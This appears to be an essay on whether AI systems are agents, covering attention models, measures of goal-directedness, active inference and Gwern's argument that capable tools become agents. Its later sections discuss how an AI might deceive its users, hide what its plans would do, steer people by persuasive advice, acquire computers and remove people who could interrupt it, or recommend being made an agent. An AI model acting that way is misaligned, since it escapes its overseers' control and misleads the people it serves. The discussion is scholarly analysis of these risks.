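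A network that got one random glimpse of 8 by 8 pixels in a 28 by 28 image was wrong 43% of the time. The error fell to 6.3% with two glimpses and 1.3% with six, about the same as for a simple network that saw the whole digit. Some of that improvement must have come from seeing more of the digit, and Mnih and colleagues did not report how a network would have done with six random glimpses. Their results are more convincing on larger images that also contained fragments of other digits, where a network with eight glimpses was wrong 10.8% of the time, compared with 16.5% for a conventional network of similar size that processed the whole image.

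The glimpse model and the transformer's attention layer both make the relevant part of the input count for more, but in different ways. *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015) contrasts glimpses, which a network chooses one after another with some randomness, with "soft" attention, which spreads weight over all locations by a fixed calculation. Glimpses can also save computation, because the network processes only the parts it selects. A successor to the glimpse model, described in *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021), uses a coarse view of the whole image to decide where to look first, much as people use peripheral vision.

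Mnih and colleagues call their network a "goal-directed agent". They also trained it to play a simple game in which the player catches a falling ball with a paddle. In this game, the network's choices changed what happened on the screen as well as what it saw. The best version caught about 85% of the balls. It had learned to follow the ball with its window, although it received rewards only for catches.

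### Six systems compared

The table below applies the five accounts to six systems. The interval-halving rule is the potter's method of always testing the middle of the remaining range. The chess program estimates how much evaluating each position would improve its choice of move, then evaluates the position with the highest estimate. The telescope program plans a night's observations by predicting what each would reveal about certain stars, and replans if clouds arrive or a filter breaks.

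| System | Intentional stance | Causal test | How well a goal predicts its choices | LawZero's three pillars | Self-maintaining individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Adds little to "on when cold" | No, but yes with its designers | Maximum for keeping the room at the set temperature | Very low: one switch and almost no intelligence | No |
| Interval-halving rule | Adds little to "test the middle" | No, but yes with its designer | Maximum for narrowing the range, zero for moving the cut-off | Very low: no preference about the glaze | No |
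| Transformer's attention layer | Adds little to the formula | No, but yes with its training | Probably above zero for accurate prediction | Very low: no preference and no outside action | No |
| Glimpse model naming digits | Useful | No, but yes with its training | Probably above zero for a right answer, zero for changing the digit | Low: no preference for one digit over another | No |
| Chess program | Useful | Yes | Above zero for finding a good move, and for winning if someone plays the move | Goal-directed, with few affordances and narrow intelligence | No |
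| Telescope program | Useful | Yes | High for knowledge of the stars, zero for changing them | Some affordances, no preference about the stars | No |

Kenton and colleagues themselves give the causal verdicts on thermostats and reward-trained networks, and Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess engine goal-directed. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions, and some are debatable. For example, someone who knows nothing about boilers might find it useful to think of a thermostat as wanting the room warm.

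The chess and telescope programs are agents in the sense that they predict the outcome of each option and choose on that basis. The halving rule and the attention layer are not agents in this sense, because neither predicts the results of its choices. The glimpse model is harder to classify. Its training favoured glimpses that led to right answers, but the trained network may pick useful glimpses without predicting their results.

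### What separates the cases

Two learners can make identical choices when only one of them is an agent. Suppose a second potter's program calculates the expected information gain of every temperature before each test, and so also chooses the middle of the range. Then the kiln's thermometer develops a fault that makes results random in one part of the range. If someone tells both programs about the fault, the calculating program will avoid those temperatures, while the halving rule will go on testing the middle. Both programs have the same predictive score in normal conditions, so the difference between them appears only when conditions change.

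A learned policy falls somewhere between a fixed rule and a fresh calculation. If someone reversed the glimpse model's controls so that asking to look left made it look right, the trained network would probably keep asking to look left. But some trained networks can adapt without further training. A language model told that two commands have swapped their effects can often switch which one it uses, with no change to its weights. Kenton and colleagues' conclusion about trained networks is a generalisation that fits current language models less well than it fitted most of the reward-trained systems of 2022.

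Systems also differ in how far ahead they look. The halving rule considers only the next test, and no other rule would do better on that problem. The telescope program might spend an hour photographing a reference star, which reveals nothing about its targets but makes next week's measurements usable. A program that compared only immediate gains would never do this. The glimpse model can learn to prepare in this way without explicit planning, because its reward comes at the end and counts towards every earlier glimpse. Looking one step ahead is enough to pass the causal test, but planning matters more for risk because, as Fornasiere and colleagues note, pursuing a lasting goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices.

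Planning further ahead doesn't turn an epistemic goal into a world goal. The telescope program may plan months ahead and still have no preference about what the stars are like. The glimpse model earns the same reward for correctly naming a 3 as for correctly naming an 8, so training gives it no reason to favour either digit. When the same design plays the ball game, training favours catching the ball over missing it. This is a world goal, even though the game's world is only 24 pixels wide.

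It can be hard to tell from behaviour which kind of goal a system has. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a choice can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate step, and nothing else connects the choice to the outcome, the system will seem at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate step as towards the outcome. The woman's choice of article can affect her knee only through what she learns. An observer would therefore find at least as much evidence that she wants knowledge as that she wants to walk without pain, even if she would never read a medical journal for its own sake. The same would be true of a machine that sought knowledge only as a means to something else.

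One way to find out, using the causal test, is to break the link between the knowledge and the outcome. Suppose the woman learns that no treatment will be available to her, whatever she reads. If she puts the articles away, she wanted the knowledge only to treat her knee. If she goes on choosing the articles that best answer her question, she also wants the knowledge for its own sake. Researchers could run the same test on a program, but only if they had identified the right outcome to disconnect and the program treated the link as broken.

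The effects of selection also depend on whether it happens inside or outside the system. When the chess program evaluates one position instead of another, nothing outside the computer changes except how much electricity it uses. Its choices affect who wins only if someone plays the move it finds. The telescope program's goal is only to gain knowledge, but it turns a heavy machine and uses hours that other astronomers wanted. A system can therefore compete with people for resources without having any preference about what happens in the rest of the world.

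The parts of a system can also look harmless when the whole is not. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a *critic* predicts the reward that each action would bring, and an *actor* takes the action that the critic rates highest. Taken separately, the critic aims only to predict accurately, and the actor only to follow the critic's ratings. Together they choose actions in order to bring about rewarded outcomes, but Kenton and colleagues describe a plausible-looking diagram of this arrangement that wrongly implies nothing in it is trying to influence the world. Anyone who claims that a system has no world goal therefore has to examine it together with whatever acts on its output.

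### Whether "agentic" names one property

Different ways of measuring agency don't put systems in roughly the same order, though they should if agency were a single quantity. The halving rule's first choice among 999 temperatures scores log 999, or 6.9, on the predictive measure, ten times the thermostat's 0.69, simply because it has more options, although only the thermostat can heat a house. The chess program prefers some outcomes to others but can't move a piece, while the telescope program can move a telescope but has no preference about the stars. Ranking these two by agency would require deciding how much preferences matter compared with affordances. The word "agency" therefore covers several properties, which probably seem like one because people and animals have all of them.

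Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, not a property of an individual system. They argue that the attribution varies with the observer and the situation, and cite a study in which some people came to see a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not. On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI systems have "more" agency than they used to.

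They have a point about measurement, because the causal test and the predictive score both depend on which variables the researcher includes. But once the researcher has fixed the variables, an experiment can test whether a program changes its choices when told that those choices now have different effects, and the result doesn't depend on the impression the program makes on people who talk to it.

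Their argument about responsibility is stronger. They warn that companies could escape blame for what their products do by persuading the public that the products are agents. Passing the causal test doesn't make a program accountable for anything. If the telescope program wastes a night, the observatory is still responsible for putting it in charge.

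## Whether a mind could think without acting

Everyone who can think can also act, or once could, so it's hard to tell from studying people whether thinking depends on acting. Philosophers have imagined creatures that have never been able to act, and asked whether such creatures could have minds.

### Strawson's Weather Watchers

The best-known example is the Weather Watchers in Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994), intelligent creatures that live rooted to the ground and take a keen interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs and desires, and they know that they live among other objects in space. But their bodies can't produce behaviour of any kind, and they have no disposition to behave. One might hope for a clear evening and feel disappointed when it rained, and nobody else could tell.

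Strawson argues against philosophers who thought that having a mind is partly a matter of how one behaves or is disposed to behave. On one such view, wanting sunshine just means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring sunshine. A Weather Watcher has no such disposition, so on this view it can't want anything. Strawson replies that desires are also tied to feelings. A creature that is pleased when the sun comes out, and let down when it doesn't, seems to want sunshine even if it can do nothing to get it. If that description makes sense, a disposition to act can't be part of what "desire" means.

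An imagined case can show at most that an idea contains no contradiction. It doesn't explain how Weather Watchers could come to exist. Evolution would be unlikely to produce them, because intelligence that never affects behaviour can't help its owner survive. This is a good reason not to expect to find any, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

A more damaging objection is that the Weather Watchers still seem to direct their thoughts. A Watcher trying to work out whether two storms will meet has to keep its mind on the storms and off the sunset. If that counts as doing something, the Watchers act, although nobody can see it. Strawson ruled out only behaviour in the ordinary sense of things done with the body, so whether the Watchers think without acting depends on whether thinking is itself a kind of action.

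### How much of thinking is something people do

Strawson (2003) argued in *Mental ballistics* that very little thinking is action. A person can set her mind to a problem, concentrate and shut out distractions, but then she can only wait for something to occur to her. She can't steer the thinking itself, just as she can't steer a ball once she has thrown it.

One argument for this view is that nobody can choose a particular thought before having it. The philosopher Alfred Mele discusses someone who tries to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g". If "goat" comes to mind, the person can't have decided to think of it, because deciding that would already have involved thinking of it. Mele accepts that remembering "goat" is not an intentional action, but he thinks that getting oneself to think of seven such animals can be.

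Antonia Peacocke explains how this is possible in *Mental Action*. An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In an example she takes from Donald Davidson, someone intentionally turns on a light and, with the same movement, unintentionally alerts a prowler he doesn't know about. Similarly, a player in a word game who needs an adjective might reject a few nouns and then think of "squishy". She intentionally thought of an adjective, but she didn't intentionally think of "squishy". This answers the argument about goats, but it concedes that people don't pick their individual thoughts.

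Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, argues that Strawson demands an unreasonable degree of control. Strawson seems to count a mental event as an action only if the thinker brings it about directly, without doing something else first. Seli argues that even the mental events Strawson accepts as actions don't meet this requirement. Bodily actions often don't meet it either. A good darts player who hits the bullseye does so intentionally, despite being unable to steer the dart after letting go of it. Control of this kind comes in degrees. Someone who sets out to add 67 and 78 will almost certainly get the answer, while someone who sets out to have an original idea may not have one.

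Strawson also appeals to how thinking feels to him, which is mostly like waiting. Seli suspects that Strawson's beliefs about thinking have influenced this feeling, and cites an experiment by Lynn and colleagues. People tend to perceive the time between their own action and its effect as shorter than it really is, and psychologists often use this tendency to measure how much control people feel. In the experiment, the tendency was weaker in people who had just read essays against free will. The experiment involved bodily movements, so it is only indirect evidence about thought. Beliefs may also influence the feelings of people who think they control their thoughts, so feelings are poor evidence for either side.

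Other philosophers give action a much larger role. As Seli reports, Christopher Peacocke counts judging, deciding and calculating as actions. In *Meditation and the scope of mental action*, Upton and Brent (2018) use meditation to argue that Strawson has overlooked some kinds of mental action. Someone who keeps returning her attention to her breath is doing something, rather than waiting for an answer to arrive. Wayne Wu argues that any action involves selecting what to respond to and how to respond from many options, and that attention does the selecting. He also points out that a single action can be partly controlled and partly automatic. For example, a walker chooses where to go but not how to bend each knee.

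Sebastian Watzl goes further and argues that attention is always something a person does. On his account, attending means ranking the contents of one's mind by priority, and people do this even when a loud noise captures their attention. Weather Watchers would then be active whenever they attend to anything. That doesn't make them agents, because a Watcher may attend to thunder purely by reflex.

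Everyone in this dispute, including Strawson, agrees that people can set their minds to a question. This ability is enough to make an ordinary Weather Watcher an agent, because the Watcher can choose to think about the storms, expecting to find out whether they will meet. It can't pursue its world goals, such as a clear evening, but it can pursue its epistemic goals.

A mind without any agency would be a Watcher that can't even choose what to attend to or think about. The brightest or loudest thing always captures its attention, and each thought leads to the next by association. It could still see a dark cloud and come to believe that rain was coming, so it would have cognition. Unless its associations happened to be very well organised, it would probably be bad at long chains of reasoning, because nothing would bring it back to the problem when its thoughts wandered.

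### Believing on the evidence and choosing a question

A creature might be unable to choose what it believes but still able to choose which questions to think about. Offering a Weather Watcher a fortune won't make it believe in the middle of a storm that the sun is shining. According to PhilPapers' summary, Pamela Hieronymi (2006) claims that forming a belief is less than voluntary and so differs from a bodily action. Deciding whether to think about the storm or the history of the valley differs from forming a belief, because the evidence about either subject doesn't determine which is worth the time.

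Jane Friedman has developed this contrast in her work on the norms of inquiry. On her account, to inquire is to have an attitude such as curiosity towards a question and to aim at settling it, which someone can do without moving. Friedman argued in 2020 that the norms for inquiring well can conflict with the traditional norms for believing well. She imagines standing in the street and counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. She also has excellent evidence about the people and traffic around her, and by traditional standards she may form any belief that this evidence supports. But drawing conclusions about them would make her lose count, so as an inquirer she ought not to do it.

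Friedman takes this as a reason to rethink the traditional norms. Another option is to keep both sets of norms and treat them as applying to different questions. The evidence determines what the person counting should think about the traffic if she considers it, and her aim determines whether she should consider it. A promise to meet a friend could also require her to stop counting, but it wouldn't change what the evidence supports.

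If the two sets of norms can be kept apart in this way, a being could believe exactly what its evidence supports about every question it considered, yet have no say in which questions those were. Something would still have to select them, because even a simple belief has endless consequences. "It is raining" implies that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, that it is raining or the moon is made of chalk, and so on. No finite mind can infer them all, but a habit or a fixed rule could select among them without any goal, as the nurse's chart selects questions.

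### The argument from perception

Some philosophers think that the Weather Watchers fail at an earlier stage, because a creature that couldn't act couldn't perceive. Their argument has three premises:

1. To perceive things, a creature has to know how its sensations would change if it moved.
2. Only a creature that can act could have this knowledge.
3. A creature that couldn't perceive would have nothing to think about.

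If all three are true, a creature that can't act can't think.

Alva Noë defended the first premise in *Action in Perception* (2004). Someone looking at a tomato receives light only from its front, but sees a round object and not a red disc. Noë's explanation is that the viewer implicitly understands that moving her head would bring more of the tomato into view. One piece of evidence comes from devices that turn a camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's skin. Paul Bach-y-Rita found that users who controlled the camera came to perceive objects out in front of them, whereas people who only received the vibrations felt a tickling on the skin.

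In *Consciousness in Action* (1998), Susan Hurley criticised the picture of the mind as a sandwich, with perception and action as the bread and thought as the filling. She argued that what people perceive can depend directly on what they are trying to do. When people with weakened eye muscles try to look to the side, they may see the whole scene jump, even though the eye and the image in it have hardly moved. This is strong evidence that attempts to move affect perception, but it doesn't show that someone who never tried to move would perceive nothing.

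Kenneth Aizawa replied to Noë in 2007 with evidence from people who were awake while paralysed by drugs. This sometimes happens by accident in surgery, when a patient receives a muscle relaxant but too little anaesthetic. Some of these patients later describe what they heard and felt while completely unable to move. Hearing and touch are better evidence than sight, because an image that stays perfectly still on the retina fades within seconds. Sight therefore needs the image to change, but movement in the scene can change it even when the eye is still.

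Aizawa's evidence rules out the claim that people have to move to perceive, but not Noë's claim that they need to know what would happen if they moved. The paralysed patients had moved all their lives and presumably kept that knowledge. A creature may need to act to acquire an ability but not to use it, just as a retired pianist with damaged hands may hear things in a recording that she learned to hear by playing.

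The second premise therefore matters most for the Weather Watchers, and the evidence for it is weak. The best test comes from people who have been able to move very little since early childhood. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, in severe cases from the first months of life. Von Gontard and colleagues (2002) found that children and adolescents with the disease had normal intelligence on average, which shows that a child can develop normal intelligence with much less movement than usual. It doesn't show what would happen to someone who had never acted at all, because these children could still move their eyes and usually their faces.

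A creature could also learn how movement changes sensations without causing the movement. If the wind rocks a Weather Watcher from side to side, nearby bushes will shift across its view more than distant hills. From this it could learn which things are near and what it would see if it moved further. The kittens that rode in a gondola had similar experiences and later failed the tests of depth perception, but that may be because they had stopped paying attention. The wind would give the Watcher the relevant data, but we don't know whether the Watcher could learn from them.

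The third premise is plausible for creatures like people, but it leaves open which thoughts depend on action. Gareth Evans argued that hearing a sound as coming from the left is closely connected with knowing which way to turn or reach. A Weather Watcher can't turn, so it may be unclear what "left" could mean to it. Perhaps it could connect its sensations with one another instead. If rain on one side of its body usually follows lightning on the same side of its view, it can learn that both come from one direction. It might still lack ideas that people get from acting, such as what it is like to lift something heavy, but it could think about a great deal else without them.

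### Active inference

Active inference is a mathematical theory in which perceiving and acting serve the same purpose. It comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*, which holds that living things behave as if they were minimising their surprise. The surprise of an observation is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the creature's internal model assigned to the observation. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate, so the theory uses an easier quantity called *free energy*, which is never lower than the surprise. A creature can lower its free energy through perception, which changes its beliefs to fit its sensations, or through action, which changes its sensations to fit its beliefs.

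A creature that is making plans doesn't yet know what it will observe, so the theory scores each plan by its *expected free energy*. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, divide this into a practical part and an epistemic part. In one common form, the score of a plan is

*G* = −Σ *Q*(*o*) log *p̃*(*o*) − expected information gain

where *Q*(*o*) is how likely the plan is to lead to outcome *o*, and *p̃*(*o*) expresses how much the creature prefers that outcome, written as a probability. Plans with lower scores are better. A plan can get a low score by making preferred outcomes likely or by teaching the creature something.

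For example, a fox can visit one of two burrows. It knows the old burrow well and finds a vole there half the time. The new burrow always has a vole if it is in use and never has one if it is abandoned. The fox thinks there is a 40% chance it is in use. The fox's preferences are 0.8 for finding a vole and 0.2 for finding nothing, so under those preferences a vole has a surprisal of 0.32 bits and an empty burrow has a surprisal of 2.32 bits.

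| | Old burrow | New burrow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a vole | 50% | 40% |
| Average cost of the outcome | 1.32 bits | 1.52 bits |
| Expected information gain about the burrow | 0 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Expected free energy | 1.32 bits | 0.55 bits |

The new burrow has the better score, although the fox is less likely to eat there. After one visit, the fox will know whether the new burrow is in use, so it will have nothing more to learn there. It will then choose by preference alone, returning to the new burrow if it found a vole and to the old one if it didn't.

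The information term counts even when the information has no value for any decision. If the fox were leaving the area for good tonight, the scores in the table would stay the same, and it would still go to the new burrow. An active-inference agent therefore has a separate epistemic goal, which it trades off against its preferences at a fixed rate.

Active inference covers both knowing and wanting with one formula, but that doesn't show that no mind can separate them. The formula adds two terms, and a modeller can neutralise either one. If the fox is indifferent between finding a vole and finding nothing, each outcome carries the same one-bit penalty, so the plans differ only in information gain. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar distinction. Minimising free energy makes an agent's model fit the world, and if the agent has preferences, it also leads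 the agent towards the outcomes it favours.

### The dark room

If living things try to avoid surprise, they should apparently find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* recounts that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated this old objection in a recent book. He thinks that because animals don't live like this, perception and action must be for more than reducing surprise.

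Defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on what a creature's model leads it to expect. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) say in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* that most agents would find it highly surprising to be shut in a dark room. If an animal expects to spend one hour in a thousand in the dark, every dark hour has a surprise of about 10 bits, however little happens. Evolution can also build in expectations, such as not being short of water. A bat would have a different model, so it can stay in a dark cave without surprise.

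*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* accepts this reply but rejects another, that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. By that reasoning, an agent that preferred dark rooms would be optimistic when it entered one, so calling agents optimistic would not explain what they do.

The reply about expectations answers the objection, but only by using "expect" to mean "want". A fox that has found no food for three days may correctly predict that it will be hungry tomorrow. According to the theory, the fox still "expects" to be fed, and goes hunting for that reason. This second expectation is not a forecast, since the fox acts on it even when it forecasts the opposite. The principle therefore can't predict whether an animal will leave the room until someone specifies what the animal wants.

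### Doubts about where curiosity comes from

Supporters of active inference often say that curiosity follows from minimising free energy, whereas other theories have to add it as a separate assumption. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argue that it doesn't follow. Free energy is useful because it is never lower than surprise, so a creature that reduces it also limits its surprise. Expected free energy usually lacks this property. The new burrow's expected free energy is 0.55 bits, which is lower than the average surprise of its outcomes, 1.52 bits, because learning something lowers expected free energy without making a vole any more likely.

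Millidge and colleagues then derive what they regard as the natural extension of free energy into the future, which equals the expected free energy *plus* the expected information gain. For the fox, this is 1.32 bits for the old burrow and 0.55 + 0.97 = 1.52 bits for the new one, so the fox should stay with the old burrow. They show that this quantity can be written as a term for reaching preferred outcomes and a penalty for gaining information, so an agent minimising it would explore as little as possible. In their view, the usual formula encourages curiosity only because its definition subtracts the information gain.

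They don't object to using the formula. They also propose another starting point, minimising the difference between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants, which leads to the same information term. This requires the modeller to give the agent an unbiased model for predicting and a biased one for wanting. They note that the usual theory also seems to need two models. So even in active inference, an agent's predictions and preferences are separate.

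Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, have since derived expected free energy from ordinary free energy by adding what they call *epistemic priors* to the agent's model. These built-in assumptions favour, among other things, situations with clear observations and observations from which the agent can learn about its world. In one test, an agent had to find a reward in one arm of a T-shaped maze and could first visit a place that showed which arm was right. The researchers conclude from their experiments that epistemic priors are necessary and sufficient for this kind of information seeking. Without them, the agent would still form beliefs and pursue the outcomes it preferred, but would have no separate drive to seek information. If its preferences were also removed, it would only form beliefs.

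## The argument that capable tools must become agents

Karnofsky thought that developers could have a highly intelligent program display its conclusions and leave people to act on them, without making the program less intelligent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, Gwern argues that such a tool would lose to an agent. The agent would be more useful, because people want things done and not just advice on how to do them. It would be more intelligent, because the methods that teach a system to act can also teach it what to study and what to compute. The claim about intelligence is more original, since the claim about usefulness was already common.

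### Gwern's argument in five steps

Gwern doesn't number the steps of his argument about intelligence, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some data and some computations improve a system's answers much more than others.
2. The best way to select them depends on what the earlier ones revealed.
3. Selecting them is therefore a *sequential decision problem*, in which each choice affects what the chooser knows or can do when it makes the next.
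4. Systems that learn how to make decisions, usually by reinforcement learning, solve such problems best.
5. A system that contains a learned decision-maker is an agent.

If all five are true, the most intelligent systems will be agents, and a developer who insists on a tool will get something less intelligent. Gwern finds choices of this kind at five levels:

| Where the choice occurs | Example |
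|---|---|
| Within a computation | A network spends longer on a hard image than on an easy one |
| In training | A program learns how much to adjust a network after each batch of examples |
| In data selection | A network that has had 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat requests more cats |
| In design | One network proposes a structure for another, sees how well it performs and proposes a better one |
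| In the environment | A Go program plays against itself and learns from positions that no human game contained |

### How well the steps hold up

Data do differ in value, as the example of the potter's tiles showed. Gwern adds that records of human behaviour leave out whatever people avoid doing. In the board game Go, a ladder is a long chase across the board, and good players rarely play out one that they can see will fail. A program that has only imitated their games may respond badly when an opponent starts one. Such gaps matter more in longer tasks. An imitator might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong on each move, and then make only bad moves because it has no examples of its new situation. It would make about 0.05 bad moves on average in a ten-move task, but about 5 in a hundred-move task.

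The best selection often, but not always, depends on earlier results. A developer can fix the shortage of cats by deciding in advance to use equal numbers of cats and dogs. A researcher can write out an efficient schedule of experiments before running any.

When the best selection does depend on earlier results, making that selection is a sequential decision problem by definition. But the definition doesn't specify what kind of system can solve the problem, and the potter's halving rule solves one without learning or predicting anything. Gwern gives an example from the mathematics of queues. If *n* customers each join a queue at random, the longest delay grows roughly as log *n* / log log *n*. If each looks at two random queues and joins the shorter, it grows only as log log *n*, and looking at a third queue adds little. Choosing between two queues therefore greatly reduces the longest delay,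 but it requires only a simple rule.

The case for learned decision-makers is strongest in tasks where useful data are very rare. Gwern imagines training a robot arm on recordings of random movements. If a successful grip takes eight movements in the right order, with ten options for each, only one recording in 100 million will show a success. A robot that tries movements itself and gets a signal after each correct one can find the sequence one movement at a time, in at most 80 attempts.

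This advantage depends on getting intermediate feedback. If the robot finds out only whether the whole grip succeeded, it will need about 50 million attempts on average, even if it never repeats one. Gwern accepts that an agent with a poor method of exploring may do no better than a system that isn't an agent. A passive learner could also learn the grip from a single film of someone doing it correctly.

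Gwern also concedes that learned selection is harder to build and can take much more computing to train. If training a selector takes as much computing as 500 ordinary runs, and the selector saves 5% of each run, it takes 10,000 runs to recover the computing spent on training. He expects learned selection to win in the long run, as computers improve and tasks become harder and more valuable. That is plausible for problems that come up constantly, but a learned selector may not be the best choice for every problem.

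### The proof that agents include tools

Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do whatever a tool does, since it can answer questions and take no other action. The best agent therefore does as well as the best tool even when acting doesn't help, and better when it does. The proof resembles that of Good's theorem, in which someone who looks before deciding can always ignore what she sees.

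An ideal agent would know when to ignore its extra options, but a trained agent has to learn this. Gwern himself says he is assuming that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where action is useless, and a long enough future for the benefit to outweigh what it loses while learning.

For example, suppose a program can run a search before each answer, but each search deducts 1 point from its score. Searches either add 3 points to every answer or add nothing, and the program needs 100 trials to find out which. If they help, it gains 2 points per question from the start. If they don't, it ends up 100 points behind a program that can't search. Over 1,000 questions, the trials are worth running if the chance that searches help is above about 5%. Over 100 questions, the chance has to be above about 33%. So an agent may do better than a tool on average and still do worse on many particular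 jobs.

The proof also compares an agent with a tool working alone. If a program displays "fire the next tile at 0.25" and the potter does it, together they can run every experiment that an agent with its own kiln could run, and learn the same things. Where a person can carry out the tool's suggestions, then, the agent's advantage is that it learns faster and doesn't take up the person's time. A tool could make the choices inside a computation by itself, without acting in the outside world.

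The proof also does not show that the best agent is the best for its users. An agent with a goal for the world could act only as a tool, but it might achieve more of its goal by misleading its users.

### From choosing computations to having goals for the world

The weakest step is the claim that a system is an agent if it contains a learned decision-maker. Gwern's examples of agency range from a program that adjusts a learning rate to a drone that kills its target on sight. The program may count as an agent if it predicts the results of its adjustments, but the only outcome it favours is a more accurate network. The five steps do not show that such a program would also have preferences about the outside world.

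In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) cites some of the same experiments as Gwern but draws the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning need not produce agents. In these experiments, researchers used reinforcement learning to train attention mechanisms, control access to a network's memory and design new networks. Drexler and Gwern agree about what the experiments found, so their disagreement here is largely about what the word "agent" covers. Drexler's usage is more helpful for judging danger, because a network that has learned which part of a photograph to process has no reason to resist being switched off.

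A program could still acquire a goal for the world in other ways. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that a program clever enough to plan its own search for an answer might start by acquiring more computers and removing anyone likely to interrupt it. To do this, the program would have to consider actions in the world as well as computations, and have some means of taking those actions.

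More often, developers supply the goal themselves. Gwern describes how YouTube went from predicting which video a user would watch next to choosing recommendations by reinforcement learning. The lead researcher said in 2019 that this had produced the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The gain came from accounting for how recommendations affected users later, which the predictive models had ignored. This is a world goal, because the system favours some effects on users over others. But the system has this goal because its designers rewarded those effects, not as a by-product of learning to predict better.

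Gwern makes a similar point about Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool. Google presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps the ones that people use most. The routes it suggests also change the traffic it then measures. Gwern therefore calls Google Maps a "secret agent". He is right that the software and the company's testing together can pursue a goal that the route-finder alone does not have. However, a route-finder doesn't need to maximise its number of users to find good routes.

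### Which of Gwern's examples have lasted

Gwern collected most of his examples before 2020, when the language model GPT-3 showed how much a system could learn from predicting text. Several have held up well. Attention has become a core part of nearly all large language models. Gwern cited early attempts to improve whole translations and summaries by reinforcement learning, and developers now routinely finish training language models in a similar way. He notes that good ratings for this are hard to get, because human raters easily fall for answers that are fluent but wrong. Networks that learned how long to compute were experimental in 2016. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models that reason at length before answering.

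The success of attention supports only part of Gwern's argument, however. Weighting some information more heavily turned out to be very useful, but it did not require reinforcement learning. Developers train attention layers along with the rest of the network, mostly by next-word prediction, and no separate decision-maker has to learn where to attend.

Other examples have fared worse. Gwern quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who suspected in January 2019 that automated search would replace all the recent tricks for designing and training networks within ten years. That deadline hasn't passed, but most large language models are still variations on the transformer, which people designed in 2017. Transformers that can call an ordinary search engine have mostly replaced networks with a specially designed external memory. Language models also acquired most of their general knowledge passively,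 from text that people and filtering programs had chosen, whereas Gwern's argument about data selection suggests they should ask for whichever passage would teach them most.

GPT-3 also changed Gwern's mind about the danger that a tool might contain agent-like processes. He had thought this danger mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Pretraining on fixed text therefore counts against his claim that capability needs active selection, but also against the assumption that a system trained only to predict will show no signs of agency.

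### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in 2012, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He accepted that a planning tool might be the best design, but denied that it would be simple or obviously safe. He thought Karnofsky's two-step description left four hard parts unexplained: how the program understands what the user wants, predicts outcomes, finds a good plan without checking every possible plan, and explains the plan it finds.

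Some problems have too many possible plans for a program to check them all. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a given sequence of moves will do, but it took about 30 years of research to establish that some positions need 20 moves and to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that planned better than people would need to invent search methods, and its suggestions would depend on those methods as well as on the user's goal. This is a good reason to think that a capable tool must choose its own computations, but it doesn't show that the tool must care what happens in the world.

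Explaining a plan is more dangerous. A chess program's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of possible positions. If designers ask for plans that people can understand, the program has to predict how people will react to different explanations and choose between them. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair. This outcome meets the program's goal because the disease is gone and no money was spent on treatment.

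Drexler suggests avoiding this by scoring advice on what would happen *if the person followed it*. Suppose a strict exercise programme would cure 90% of the patients who followed it, but only 20% would follow it. A gentle programme would cure 60%, and 80% would follow it. An adviser scored on how many patients recover would recommend the gentle programme, which cures 48% of them instead of 18%. It would also score higher by making its advice more persuasive, honestly or not. An adviser scored on outcomes among those who follow its advice would recommend the strict programme and gain nothing from persuading anyone. This is safer, but the strict programme would be the worse choice for most patients, so they would also need a separate forecast of whether they would keep it up. Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems that tell people what they like to hear.

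### Why a tool might recommend becoming an agent

Stuart Armstrong makes a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with her resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anyone she could hire. Armstrong argues that, for almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan, which might just lead her to consult the tool constantly and always do what it suggests.

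One commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop would not create an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't prevent it from suggesting a plan that turns it into an agent. He is right, because the instruction limits how long the tool runs, not what its plan contains. But the argument applies only to tools that consider such plans. A route-finder chooses only among routes, so it doesn't consider taking control of the car. A tool asked how to shorten a hospital's waiting lists might well consider managing the appointments itself, and that might be the best plan.

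Armstrong says the argument certainly works in a toy example, but that how far it extends to real systems needs a much longer discussion. He adds that a tool might be motivated to hide what its plan would do, depending on the preferences its designers had given it. It would have that motive only if it preferred people to adopt the plan, and that preference is already a goal for the world. A tool without it could openly recommend being made an agent, and a person could refuse. The more likely danger is that people will agree because the plan is good, which is an economic reason for building agents.

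### What it costs to keep people involved

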